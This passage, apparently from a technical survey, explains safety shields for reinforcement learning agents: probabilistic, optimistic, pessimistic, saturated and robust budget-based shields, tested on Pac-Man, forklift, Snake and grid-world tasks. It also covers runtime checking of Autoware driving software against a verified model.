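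In the aircraft task, the agent has to work out whether the intruder follows the rules of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system. An intruder that follows them won't accelerate towards the agent's altitude, so a gentle manoeuvre is enough. Two independent signals can indicate that the intruder follows the rules, each with a false-positive rate of $10^{-4}$. This rate is above the allowed error probability of $10^{-7}$, but the probability that both signals are wrong is $10^{-8}$, so the agent can use the gentle manoeuvre only if both indicate that the intruder follows the rules.

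The learned inference policies were good but not always the best. On the irregular tracks, a fixed rule that used new measurements at every step scored 9.6, against 9.1 for the learned policy. On the smooth tracks, the learned policy scored 9.1, against 6.4 for the same rule and 8.7 for a rule that waited 20 steps. The choice of statistical method also affected the results. On the single hill, where the noise was uniform instead of normal, the adaptive shield did no better than the fixed one when it used a cruder inequality (Chebyshev's instead of Hoeffding's).

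Feng and colleagues also varied the budget. On the smooth tracks with the noisy sensor, a budget of 0.1 per episode raised the return to 10.2, but the agent crashed 124 times in training, more often than the agent with no shield. This is consistent with the theorem, since a budget of 0.1 per episode allows hundreds of violations over thousands of episodes. A budget of $10^{-3}$ resulted in 0.3 crashes on average, and budgets of $10^{-5}$ or less resulted in none.

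Running the shields added less than 15% to the training time. Most of the cost is in the expert's work, because someone has to find the invariant and write the model. The four case studies produced 32 statements to prove. KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial hints, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the others in under an hour. (The section on guaranteed safe AI takes up the falling cost of writing proofs.)

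### Real driving software

In all these experiments, the simulator conformed to the model except where the researchers deliberately disturbed it. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) measured how often existing software fits a verified model. Autoware is an open-source system for self-driving cars. Its controller receives a planned path as a series of target points and computes the steering and acceleration. No part of the controller comes from reinforcement learning, but like a learned controller, it is too complicated to verify directly.

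Ishii adapted an existing dL model of a ground robot and proved in KeYmaera X that the vehicle stays close to an arc leading to its target point and arrives at nearly the right speed. The proof covers how closely the vehicle follows its plan, but not whether the plan avoids other cars.

He then drove 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku, in Tokyo, in each of two simulators and cut the recordings into stretches that end at a target point. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

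| Stretches of driving | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Met all the model's conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all the model's conditions but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a condition on the way | 6.8% | 11.5% |
| Began outside the initial condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The second row agrees with the proof, because the car always reached its target when the conditions held. But the conditions didn't hold in about one stretch in six in the simple simulator and almost one in four in the detailed one, so the proof doesn't cover those stretches. Some of the violations were accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s², above the model's limit of 1.5. With a stricter tolerance of 5 centimetres, only 63.9% of stretches in the simple simulator and 43.7% in the detailed one met all the conditions and reached the target.

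The monitor read the car's exact position and speed from the software. The section on camera images covers agents that have to infer them from pictures. Ishii analysed the recordings after the drives and left for future work a monitor that can intervene while the car is moving.

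## Pac-Man: shields that allow a small risk

The train's shield accepted a small chance that its bounds on the brakes or the track were wrong, but it allowed no risk within those bounds. In many environments, that is impossible. A robot on a wet floor may slip whichever way it steers, so a worst-case shield has to keep it away from every pit, even if that leaves no route. Heck and colleagues tested a classical shield on a 5-by-3 grid with a slippery floor and a pit. The shield allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety.

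*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) keeps the probabilities in the model. Its shield blocks an action only if the action is much riskier than the safest one available.

### The rule

Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the lowest probability it can achieve if the agent first takes action $a$. In an unsafe state, $V_{\min}$ is 1. Everywhere else,

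$$
Q_{\min}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V_{\min}(s'),\qquad V_{\min}(s)=\min_a Q_{\min}(s,a).
$$

A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes such probabilities from a model, finds these values for every state. The shield then allows action $a$ if

$$
\delta\cdot Q_{\min}(s,a)\le V_{\min}(s),
$$

where the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta=0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action carries a 2% risk, the shield allows anything up to 4%. With $\delta=1$ it allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta=0$ it blocks nothing. The risks are stored in a table, so the designer can change $\delta$ while the agent runs.

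The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one allowed action. A fixed limit of, say, 1% would not ensure this, because in a dangerous state every action may exceed 1%. The drawback of a relative rule is that $\delta$ doesn't correspond to any particular level of safety. If the safest action carries a 40% risk, $\delta=0.5$ allows an action with an 80% risk. If the safest action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, just as a classical shield would.

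### Pac-Man and forklifts

In Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. To compute risks, the shield needs probabilities for the ghosts' moves. Jansen and colleagues watched each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it moved in each direction, given Pac-Man's rough distance and direction from it. If a ghost at some junction turned left in 30 of 40 observations with Pac-Man far to the north, the model gives that turn a probability of 0.75. The counts depend only on relative positions, so the ghost model can be reused in larger mazes.

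The safety model records where everyone is and whose turn it is, but not which dots are left. For the classic maze, this reduces the number of states from about $10^{50}$ to $10^{12}$. That is still too many, so the program takes three shortcuts:

1. It looks only ten steps ahead. This also avoids another problem, which is that over an unlimited time the probability of capture is often 1 whatever Pac-Man does, so the risks no longer distinguish good moves from bad ones.
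2. It analyses each decision separately, in models of about a million states.
3. It computes the risk from each ghost separately and combines the results as if the ghosts were independent.

The third shortcut can miss a trap. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost at each end. He can escape from either ghost alone by running towards the other end, so the separate risk from each ghost is zero. The combined estimate is therefore also zero, even though the two ghosts together have trapped him.

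The agent earned 10 points per dot, lost 1 point per step, and gained or lost 500 at the end of a game. The table shows averages over 300 training games.

| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score: unshielded | Score: shielded | Games won: unshielded | Games won: shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
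| 17×10, three ghosts | 1 hour | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped in every maze, but it did not keep Pac-Man safe. Even with one ghost, the shielded agent lost about one game in six. In the largest maze it never won, though judging by its score, it ate more than 90 dots in an average game before a ghost caught it. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield that looks ten steps ahead can't stop three or four ghosts from gradually surrounding Pac-Man. They also loosened the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress, which allowed more risky moves.

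Their second task was a warehouse where a forklift collects packages among other forklifts, in corridors that may be too narrow for two. They computed the shield only for the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic is heaviest. With no shielded crossings, the agent completed 16% of its runs. With two it completed 31%, with four 59%, and with eight 71%. Shielding more than eight made little difference.

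All of this relies on ghosts and forklifts behaving as they did in the observations. A wrong probability is harder to notice than a wrong worst-case model. In the tank, a single jump in the water level that the model rules out proves the model wrong. But if a ghost makes a turn that has a 5% probability in the model, the model may still be right. It would take many such observations to show that it isn't, and until then the shield would keep underestimating the risk.

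### Computing the shield while the agent runs

Computing risks in advance for every state wastes effort on states the agent never visits. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, compute risks only when needed. They use the fact that many agents don't have to decide at every moment. A robot that has just entered a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the other end.

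While the robot drives along the corridor, the program lists every situation the robot might find on arrival, given what the other robots could do. It extends each situation by a fixed number of further steps, called the horizon, and computes the risk of each corridor the robot could enter next. By the time the robot arrives, the shield has applied the same relative rule as before. If another robot commits to a route before then, the program can drop the alternatives and compute the risks more precisely.

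Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake has to eat five apples without running into the other. The computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. Up to 17 steps, it was always less than a second. At 20 steps, the slowest of 200 computations took about 3 seconds, and close to 30 steps the average was more than 10 seconds. The length of the snakes hardly affected the time, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with it, because the program only computes what can happen within the horizon.

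With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded agent never lost a game through a collision during training. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for the unshielded agent. But the guarantee covers only the chosen horizon. If a snake enters a dead end where it will crash after 20 steps, a shield with a 15-step horizon won't detect the danger.

### How small risks add up

Even with a perfect model and an unlimited horizon, the relative rule doesn't limit the total probability of a violation. Heck and colleagues show this with a chain of three states, which works like a robot crossing two rooms on its way to an exit. In each room the robot can go slowly, which is harmless, or hurry, which causes a crash with probability 0.1. The exit causes a crash with probability 0.1 whatever the robot does. The specification accepts a total risk of 0.2.

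The robot's total risk is $1-0.9^2=0.19$ if it hurries once, which is acceptable, but $1-0.9^3=0.271$ if it hurries twice, which isn't. In the first room, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1 if the robot goes slowly and 0.19 if it hurries. With $\delta=0.5$, the shield lets it hurry because half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. The numbers are the same in the second room, so the shield lets it hurry again.

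The shield evaluates each action on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. This assumption is reasonable in each room, but the agent can violate it every time. With 20 rooms instead of two, a robot that always hurries crashes with probability 0.89, and the shield never intervenes.

Jansen and colleagues warned that a sequence of bad choices may still cause a violation with high probability. They considered the opposite assumption, that the agent will make the worst possible choices later, combined with a fixed limit on risk. But a shield built this way might block every action in some states or restrict the agent too much to be useful.

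A shield for the two rooms needs memory, because it should let the robot hurry in the second room only if the robot went slowly in the first. The next section describes shields that keep track of a violation budget. But memory alone isn't enough, because the robot's total risk also depends on what it would have done on paths it didn't take.

### Why a shield can't have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues adapt the two properties of the tank's shield, correctness and minimal interference, to a safety threshold $\nu$, the highest total probability of a violation that the specification accepts:

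- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the agent and the shield together cause a violation with probability at most $\nu$.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if the agent's own policy already meets the threshold, the shield never changes any of its choices.

A classical shield has both when the threshold is 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small environment in which no shield can have both.

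Their proof for a threshold of 0.5 needs only one fork. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to either the left or the right crossing. At each crossing, the robot can take a detour, which is safe, or a shortcut, which always ends in a crash. There are four ways to behave:

| At the left crossing | At the right crossing | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| detour | detour | 0 |
| shortcut | detour | 0.5 |
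| detour | shortcut | 0.5 |
| shortcut | shortcut | 1 |

The first three policies meet the threshold and the fourth doesn't. Suppose the robot arrives at the left crossing and chooses the shortcut. Blocking it would interfere with the second policy, which meets the threshold, so a strongly permissive shield has to allow it. By the same argument, the shield has to allow the shortcut at the right crossing. But then a robot that follows the fourth policy crashes every time.

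The shield's correct decision depends on what the robot would have done at the other crossing. Even a full record of the run doesn't contain this information, because the robot has not been to that crossing in this run. A designer who accepts some risk therefore has to choose which of the two properties to weaken.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues build one shield for each choice. Both shields keep a running total along the path the agent has taken, but they differ in what they assume about all the other paths.

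The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up how much extra risk the agent has taken so far, and it allows a choice as long as

$$
\sum_{k}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k)-V_{\min}(s_k)\big)\;\le\;\nu-V_{\min}(s_0).
$$

Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching step $k$ along this path, given the agent's choices. The right side is the risk the specification allows beyond the unavoidable risk. If the agent chooses at random, the shield uses the average of $Q_{\min}$ over its possible actions.

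In the two rooms, the right side is $0.2-0.1=0.1$. Hurrying in the first room adds $0.19-0.1=0.09$, so the shield allows it. Hurrying in the second room would add $0.9\times0.09=0.081$, for a total of 0.171, so this time the shield blocks it. The optimistic shield fails at the fork. Either shortcut adds $0.5\times1=0.5$, exactly the limit, so the shield allows both, and the robot that always takes shortcuts always crashes.

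The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the worst policy, and allows risky choices only once that total is large enough to bring the overall risk under the threshold. In the two rooms, the worst policy has a risk of 0.271, so the agent first has to reduce the risk by 0.071. The shield makes it go slowly in the first room, which reduces the risk by 0.081, and then lets it hurry in the second. At the fork, the shield blocks both shortcuts, because when it judges either one, it assumes that the robot would have taken the other.

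The optimistic shield stops the agent once no safe policy could have made the choices seen so far. It is strongly permissive but has a weaker safety guarantee. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but less permissive, and it blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far. Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to "innocent until proven guilty" and the pessimistic one to "guilty until proven innocent".

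Both shields work poorly in highly random environments. After a dozen chance events, any single path has a tiny probability, so $\Pr(h_k)$ is close to zero and adding it hardly changes the running total. As a result, the optimistic shield almost never gets enough evidence to intervene, and the pessimistic shield almost never gets enough to loosen its restrictions.

### Saturated shields

At the fork, the pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary. A shield could allow the shortcut on the left and block it on the right, with a total risk of at most 0.5. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated because it is strongly safe and can't allow any further policy without losing that guarantee.

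An environment usually has many saturated shields, and none of them is the best. One allows the left shortcut, another allows the right one, and a third allows each shortcut with a probability of up to 0.5. Safety alone doesn't determine where the agent may take its risks, so someone has to decide.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the general proof doesn't provide a way to compute one. They approach one step by step, using a log of what an agent tries to do. Each entry records a history and the choice the agent made there. The procedure starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the log in order. For each entry, it adds permission for that choice after that history and computes the risk of the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow. If this risk is within the threshold, the procedure keeps the permission; otherwise,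 it discards it. The order matters because permitting a useless risk early in the log may prevent the procedure from permitting a useful one later.

The online version doesn't need an existing log. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent tries it, then checks after the episode whether it can safely permit that choice in future. It has to wait because, if it granted permissions immediately, a robot sent to the left crossing would get permission for the left shortcut, and a robot sent to the right crossing would get permission for the right one. Each permission would look safe on its own, but the robot would crash either way.

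Like the train's budgets, the threshold applies to each episode, so 1,000 training episodes at $\nu=0.05$ may still produce up to 50 violations on average.

### Experiments with the new shields

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on the slippery grid, two drone delivery tasks and a task in which a device has to serve requests before its battery runs out. They used an agent that ignores safety, a cautious agent and an agent that acts at random. The table shows results for the agent that ignores safety in the two drone tasks. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged over the first 50 steps. The additive shield is a variant of the relative rule. It allows an action if its risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most a fixed amount.

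| Shield | Small task, threshold 5%: violations | Small task: allowed | Large task, threshold 20%: violations | Large task: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Additive | 0.1% | 21.1% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 23.4% | 81.3% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Built online | 4.9% | 25.4% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
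| Built from a log | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 74.3% |

The optimistic shield barely reduced the risk in the small task, and the pessimistic shield allowed no more choices than the classical shield in either task. The shields built step by step resulted in almost exactly the level of risk that the specification accepts. This raised the share of allowed choices from 16% to more than 70% in the large task, but by only about five percentage points in the small one.

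The additive shield did best in the large task, where it stayed under the threshold and allowed more than any of the provably safe shields, but it isn't guaranteed to stay under the threshold. In the battery task, it let every choice through, and the agent that ignores safety caused a violation with probability 48%, whether the threshold was 1%, 5% or 20%. The original relative rule behaved exactly like a classical shield in all four tasks, because each task has a policy with no risk.

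A step-by-step shield needs a lot of data, since it may have to learn a separate permission for every history. The shields built from a log used a million steps, though in most cases 40,000 were enough to get close to the final result. Heck and colleagues also tried shields that depend only on the current state, which generalise faster. In the battery task with a random agent and a threshold of 5%, this kind of shield allowed 99% of choices, compared with 84% for the shield with memory. In both drone tasks above, however, it allowed almost nothing beyond what the classical shield did.

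The extra computation was modest. Even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries a second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of memory. All of the shields rely on the designer knowing every transition probability exactly.

### A hostile opponent

In all of these models, the other characters follow fixed probabilities. Suppose the ghost model gives a 95% probability that the ghost will turn left at a junction. The shield then assigns the right-hand path a risk of 5%. But a ghost that is trying to catch Pac-Man will follow him to the right, so the true risk is 100%.

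A stochastic game covers this case. It has the agent, an opponent who may choose any move in the model, and chance events with known probabilities. The equation for $Q_{\min}$ stays as it was, but the value of a state now depends on whose turn it is:

$$
V(s)=\begin{cases}\min_a Q(s,a) & \text{if the agent moves}\\ \max_a Q(s,a) & \text{if the opponent moves.}\end{cases}
$$

The tank's safety game is the special case without chance events, and an MDP is the special case without an opponent.

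Pranger and Könighofer added these games to their tool Tempest. The usual method for solving such equations starts with a low estimate of each risk and raises it round by round. If the program stops too early, the estimates are still too low, and the shield may allow an action it should have blocked. Tempest now uses methods with a reliable stopping rule, so the error in the computed risks stays within known limits.

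To use the tool, a designer normally has to write the model by hand in a special language that few reinforcement learning researchers know. Pranger and Könighofer therefore built MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that come with an automatic translation into that language. The worlds can contain slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other characters with their own lists of tasks, such as walking to a given cell or following the agent. Tempest computes the risk of every action once before training and then works as either a pre-shield or a post-shield.

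Pranger and Könighofer used a different rule from Jansen and colleagues. Their shield allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed threshold, and if no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky ones. In the first test, a slippery cliff, the agent had to walk past lava on tilted tiles and slipped with probability 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With either one, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it kept falling in throughout training.

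The second test was the pursuit game from the water tank section, with a threshold of 0. The pursuer in that game follows a fixed patrol route, but the guarantee would also hold if it chased the agent.

A fixed threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk any more than the relative rule does. In the two-room example, hurrying carries a risk of 0.19 each time, so a threshold of 0.2 allows it twice and the total is again 0.271. The threshold does give a rough bound on the total, because each allowed action can raise the lowest achievable risk by at most that amount. At a threshold of 0.001, 50 actions can add at most 5 percentage points. At a threshold of 0, no allowed action adds any risk, so the total stays at zero and the guarantee in the pursuit game holds for the whole run.

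The opponent in a stochastic game can choose its own moves, but it can't change the odds of the chance events. Suppose the agent would fall into the lava only if it slipped twice in a row. If the designer assumed a slipping probability of 0.1, the calculated risk is 0.01, and a shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows the move. If the probability is really 0.2, the risk is 0.04, four times the threshold, and the shield still allows the move.

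A designer who doesn't trust the slipping probability of 0.1 could let the opponent decide every slip. The shield would then be safe at any probability, but like a classical shield, it would keep the agent away from every tile from which a series of slips could end in the lava. The designer may know that the probability lies within a range, such as 0.05 to 0.2. The next section covers shields that use such ranges.

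## Media streaming and grid worlds: shields when probabilities are unknown

If a designer knows only that a robot slips with probability 0.05 to 0.2, a shield that accepts some risk must track how much risk the agent may still take, and its calculations must hold for every probability in that range. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) showed how to track the remaining risk when the designer knows every probability that matters for safety. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended the method to unknown probabilities.

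### Dividing a violation budget

The agent starts each run with a violation budget equal to the safety threshold. At every step it chooses an action and proposes a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, is no more than the current budget, and if each state's budget is at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. This risk is 1 if the rule is already broken.

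Suppose a delivery robot may crash with probability at most 0.1. A gate that it doesn't control sends it down one of two paths, and on each path it can go slowly or fast:

| Path | Probability | Risk if slow | Risk if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Quarry | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Going fast on both paths has a total risk of $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.3=0.14$, which is too much. The robot therefore has to announce budgets $c$ for the canal and $q$ for the quarry with

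$$0.8\,c+0.2\,q\le 0.1,\qquad c\ge 0,\qquad q\ge 0.02 .$$

The robot could choose $c=0.1$ and $q=0.1$. It may then always go fast along the canal. In the quarry, always going fast would exceed the budget of 0.1, but the robot can go fast at random with probability $\tfrac27$, since $\tfrac57\times0.02+\tfrac27\times0.3=0.1$. Or it could choose $q=0.3$ and $c=0.05$, always go fast in the quarry and go fast along the canal half the time. Both divisions are safe. Which is better depends on the rewards, so the agent learns the division too.

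The safety proof relies on the budget never rising on average. The budget starts at 0.1 and is 1 once the robot has crashed. If the robot crashed with probability 0.15, its average budget would then be at least 0.15, which the first condition rules out. The argument holds for any number of steps, so this shield limits the risk of the whole run, unlike the shields in the Pac-Man section, which have a horizon of ten or fifteen steps.

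The shield depends on the lowest achievable risk from every state, and underestimating that risk would break the proof, so the program computes an upper bound $\beta(s)$. It also requires the bound to be inductive, meaning that in every state some action leads to next states whose bounds average no more than $\beta(s)$. Without this property the agent could get stuck. If the bound were 0.05 in one state and 0.06 in every state that could follow, both numbers might be valid upper bounds, but an agent with a risk budget of 0.05 would have no allowed action.

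Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the 2025 shield with PPO on six simulated tasks, including Pac-Man with one ghost, where the safety abstraction had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within its threshold throughout training. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most tasks, and much more slowly in two where it had to find a way around lava because the direct route to the goal was too risky. They also compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty for violations during training, and constrained policy optimisation. Both of these soft-constraint methods seemed to learn the constraint, but they earned far less reward than the shielded agent.

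### An adversary that picks the probabilities

The 2026 version replaces the MDP with a robust MDP. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the designer supplies a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible probability distributions over next states. This creates a game in which the agent picks an action, an imagined adversary picks a distribution from the set, and chance draws the next state from it. This adversary is weaker than the opponent in the tank's safety game, who picks the next state directly and could make a robot slip every time.

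To find the lowest risk the agent can guarantee, the program applies the robust Bellman operator,

$$
(\mathcal B\beta)(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the rule is broken in } s\\[2pt] \displaystyle\min_a\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

It differs from the equation for known probabilities only in the maximum over $\mu$. When each probability lies in an interval, that maximum is easy to find. The adversary first gives every next state its lowest possible probability, then hands out the rest, starting with the most dangerous state. Take a robot on a wet tile beside a pit:

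| Next state | $\beta$ | Possible probability | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Another wet tile | 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pit | 1 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.10 |

The lower limits add up to 0.75. The adversary gives 0.09 of the remaining 0.25 to the pit, which brings it to its maximum, and 0.16 to the wet tile. The worst-case risk is $0.2\times0.1+0.1\times1=0.12$. With a single best guess of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the risk would be 0.06.

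The calculation is this simple because the adversary chooses probabilities separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes how to extend ordinary dynamic programming to rectangular models. Without rectangularity, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. But rectangularity also makes the model more pessimistic. For example, if the same polish makes every floor tile slippery, the true slipping probability is the same everywhere, but the adversary may set it to 0.2 on one tile and 0.05 on the next if that does more harm.

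The adversary may also change its choice at every step, so a shield built on such a model stays correct even if the real probability drifts over time, as long as that probability stays within its range.

As before, $\beta$ must be inductive, which now means $(\mathcal B\beta)(s)\le\beta(s)$ in every state. For rules about sequences, the program first combines the model with a specification automaton like the tank's. If the agent has budget $y$, takes action $a$ with probability $\rho(a)$ and announces a budget $v_a(s')\ge\beta(s')$ for each next state, the shield accepts the choice if

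$$
\sum_a \rho(a)\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v_a(s')\ \le\ y .
$$

In the delivery example, suppose the gate opens to the quarry with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of exactly 0.2. The division $q=0.3$, $c=0.05$ then fails, because at 0.3 the average is $0.3\times0.3+0.7\times0.05=0.125$, which is above the limit of 0.1. To keep $q=0.3$, the robot has to reduce $c$ to about 0.014, so it may go fast along the canal only one time in seven. The equal division $c=q=0.1$ still works, since the average of two equal budgets is the same at any probability. Uncertainty about the probabilities therefore restricts only an agent that wants a much larger budget in one branch than in another.

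### Soundness and near-optimality

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the robust shield is sound, meaning that if the agent follows the rule, the probability of a violation stays at or below the threshold $p$ whatever the adversary picks. They also prove that the agent always has a choice the rule allows. Both results need a finite safety abstraction and an inductive bound with $\beta\le p$ in the starting state. If the bound there is higher than $p$, the program can't build a shield.

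The second theorem concerns what the shield costs. If $\beta$ is exact, every policy that is safe against the adversary is admissible, meaning that the agent can follow it without interference. If $\beta$ is too high by at most $d$, some safe policies need slightly more budget than the shield will grant. An agent can still come close to such a policy by following the safest possible policy in a small fraction

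$$
\epsilon=\frac{d}{d+p-\beta(s_0)}
$$

of its runs, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and using the budget this saves in the others. With $d=0.001$ and a starting bound 0.099 below the threshold, $\epsilon$ is 0.01. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 in expected return, on a scale that runs from −10 to 10.

This theorem also requires that the starting bound be strictly below $p$ and that each history in the safety abstraction correspond to only one history in the full environment. Pac-Man meets the second condition when the abstraction leaves out only the coins, because the path he has taken determines which coins are left. An abstraction that leaves out something random doesn't meet it. Suppose a policy takes risks only when a data buffer is empty, and the abstraction omits the buffer. The policy may be safe because the buffer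 is seldom empty, but the shield can't take this into account. Soundness still holds, so the shield remains safe but may block the best policy.

Here "safe" means safe against the adversary, so a policy that is safe at the true probabilities but not at every probability in the sets is still forbidden.

### Why the impossibility proof doesn't apply

Heck and colleagues proved that, for thresholds between 0 and 1, no shield can allow every safe policy and only safe policies. Their shield receives the history so far and the agent's proposed choice, and returns a choice. The budget shield can allow exactly the safe policies without contradicting their proof because it also receives the agent's announcement.

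At the fork from the Pac-Man section, a coin toss decides which crossing the robot reaches, both shortcuts end in a crash, and the threshold is 0.5. With budgets, the robot must announce how much risk it will take at each crossing before the toss. To take the left shortcut, it announces a budget of 1 for the left crossing and 0 for the right, and it does the reverse to take the right shortcut. It can't announce 1 for both, because the average would be 1, which is above the threshold. Every safe policy is therefore allowed under some announcement, but taking both shortcuts never is.

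If the designer fixed the division in advance, the result would be a shield in Heck and colleagues' sense, and the impossibility would apply again. The saturated shields they found at the fork correspond to different fixed divisions: all of the budget for the left, all for the right, or half for each.

This solution requires the agent to choose a budget for every possible next state as well as an action. The 2026 experiments simplify this by having the agent pick only two actions and the odds between them, which is enough because an optimal choice never needs to mix more than two. A fixed heuristic then sets the budgets by starting from the bounds $\beta$ and raising them all by the same amount until their average reaches the present budget. If the average of the bounds already exceeds the present budget under the chosen actions, a precomputed safe choice replaces them.

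The heuristic keeps the soundness guarantee but loses some permissiveness. In the delivery example with known probabilities, it raises both bounds by 0.096, to $c=0.096$ and $q=0.116$. The robot may then go fast along the canal 96% of the time but in the quarry only 34% of the time. If all the reward came from speed in the quarry, the agent would need $q=0.3$, a value the heuristic never produces even though the theorem allows it.

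### Estimating the ranges from samples

When the designer doesn't know the ranges, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them. For each state and action, a simulator draws $N$ next states, and the program counts how often each one occurs. From the counts it computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934 that is exact for any sample size. The interval contains every probability at which the observed count would not be too surprising. If the designer accepts an error probability of $\tau$ for an interval, a next state that never occurred in $N$ samples gets an upper limit $u$ with

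$$(1-u)^N=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

All the intervals have to be right at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, however the errors are related. To limit the overall error probability to at most 0.05 with 1,000 transitions, the designer sets $\tau=0.05/1000=0.00005$. The upper limit on the probability of a bad outcome that never occurred is then about 0.0105 after 1,000 tries and about 0.0005 after 20,000.

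Spreading the error over a million transitions instead of 1,000 raises the limit for an outcome never seen in 1,000 tries only from 0.0105 to about 0.017. Reducing the overall error from 0.05 to 0.0001 takes only about 60% more samples for the same limit. Greater precision needs much more data, since a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many samples. Outcomes that do occur need even more data for the same gain in precision. An outcome seen in 10% of 1,000 samples gets a range of roughly 0.07 to 0.15, and one seen in 10% of 20,000 samples gets a range of 0.09 to 0.11, so twenty times the data makes the range only about four and a half times narrower.

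Small limits also add up over a run. Suppose each of 100 steps could end in a fatal outcome that has never been observed. If the limit on that outcome's probability is 0.0105 per step, the adversary can cause a violation with probability 0.65, so no shield could meet even a threshold of 0.5. With a limit of 0.0005, the probability of a violation falls to about 0.05.

Samples alone can never prove that a transition is impossible, because the upper limit stays above zero however large $N$ is. Without further knowledge, the program would have to assume that every action in every state might lead straight into the pit. The adversary could then keep trying forever, and over an unlimited time the robot would fall in with probability 1 whatever it did. The designer therefore has to supply one of two things:

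- **The transition graph.** This lists which next states are possible after each action, without probabilities. Impossible transitions get probability zero, and the program estimates only the rest.
- **A minimum probability $p_{\min}$.** Every transition that exists has at least this probability. Once the lower limits of the observed next states add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, there is no room left for another one. If an action always led to the same state, 207 samples would be enough for $p_{\min}=0.05$ at the error level above, and 1,055 for $p_{\min}=0.01$.

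Either one is an assumption about the real environment. If the graph omits a move the ghost can make, more samples won't fix the shield.

When the probability ranges are estimated, the soundness theorem holds only at the chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence and a threshold of 0.01, the 5% chance that the ranges are wrong is larger than the 1% risk the specification allows, so a designer with a strict threshold should also use a much higher confidence level.

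Near-optimality carries over as well, but the proven bound is very loose at realistic sample sizes. The fraction $\epsilon$ grows to

$$
\epsilon+\gamma^T+\frac{T\eta+\Delta}{\kappa+T\eta+\Delta},
$$

where $\eta$ measures how far the true distributions may lie from others in the estimated sets, $\Delta$ is the resulting error in the lowest achievable risks, $\kappa$ is the margin by which some policy beats the threshold in the worst case, and the designer may pick the number of steps $T$ that gives the best bound. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.01$ and $\kappa=0.05$, even the best choice of $T$ gives a result of about 0.99, which permits the agent to lose nearly everything. It falls to about 0.02 only when $\eta$ is around one in a million. The theorem therefore establishes that the loss vanishes as the samples accumulate, and experiments have to show how fast.

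### Six tasks and four shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used three environments in two variants each:

| Task | What must not happen | Required probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
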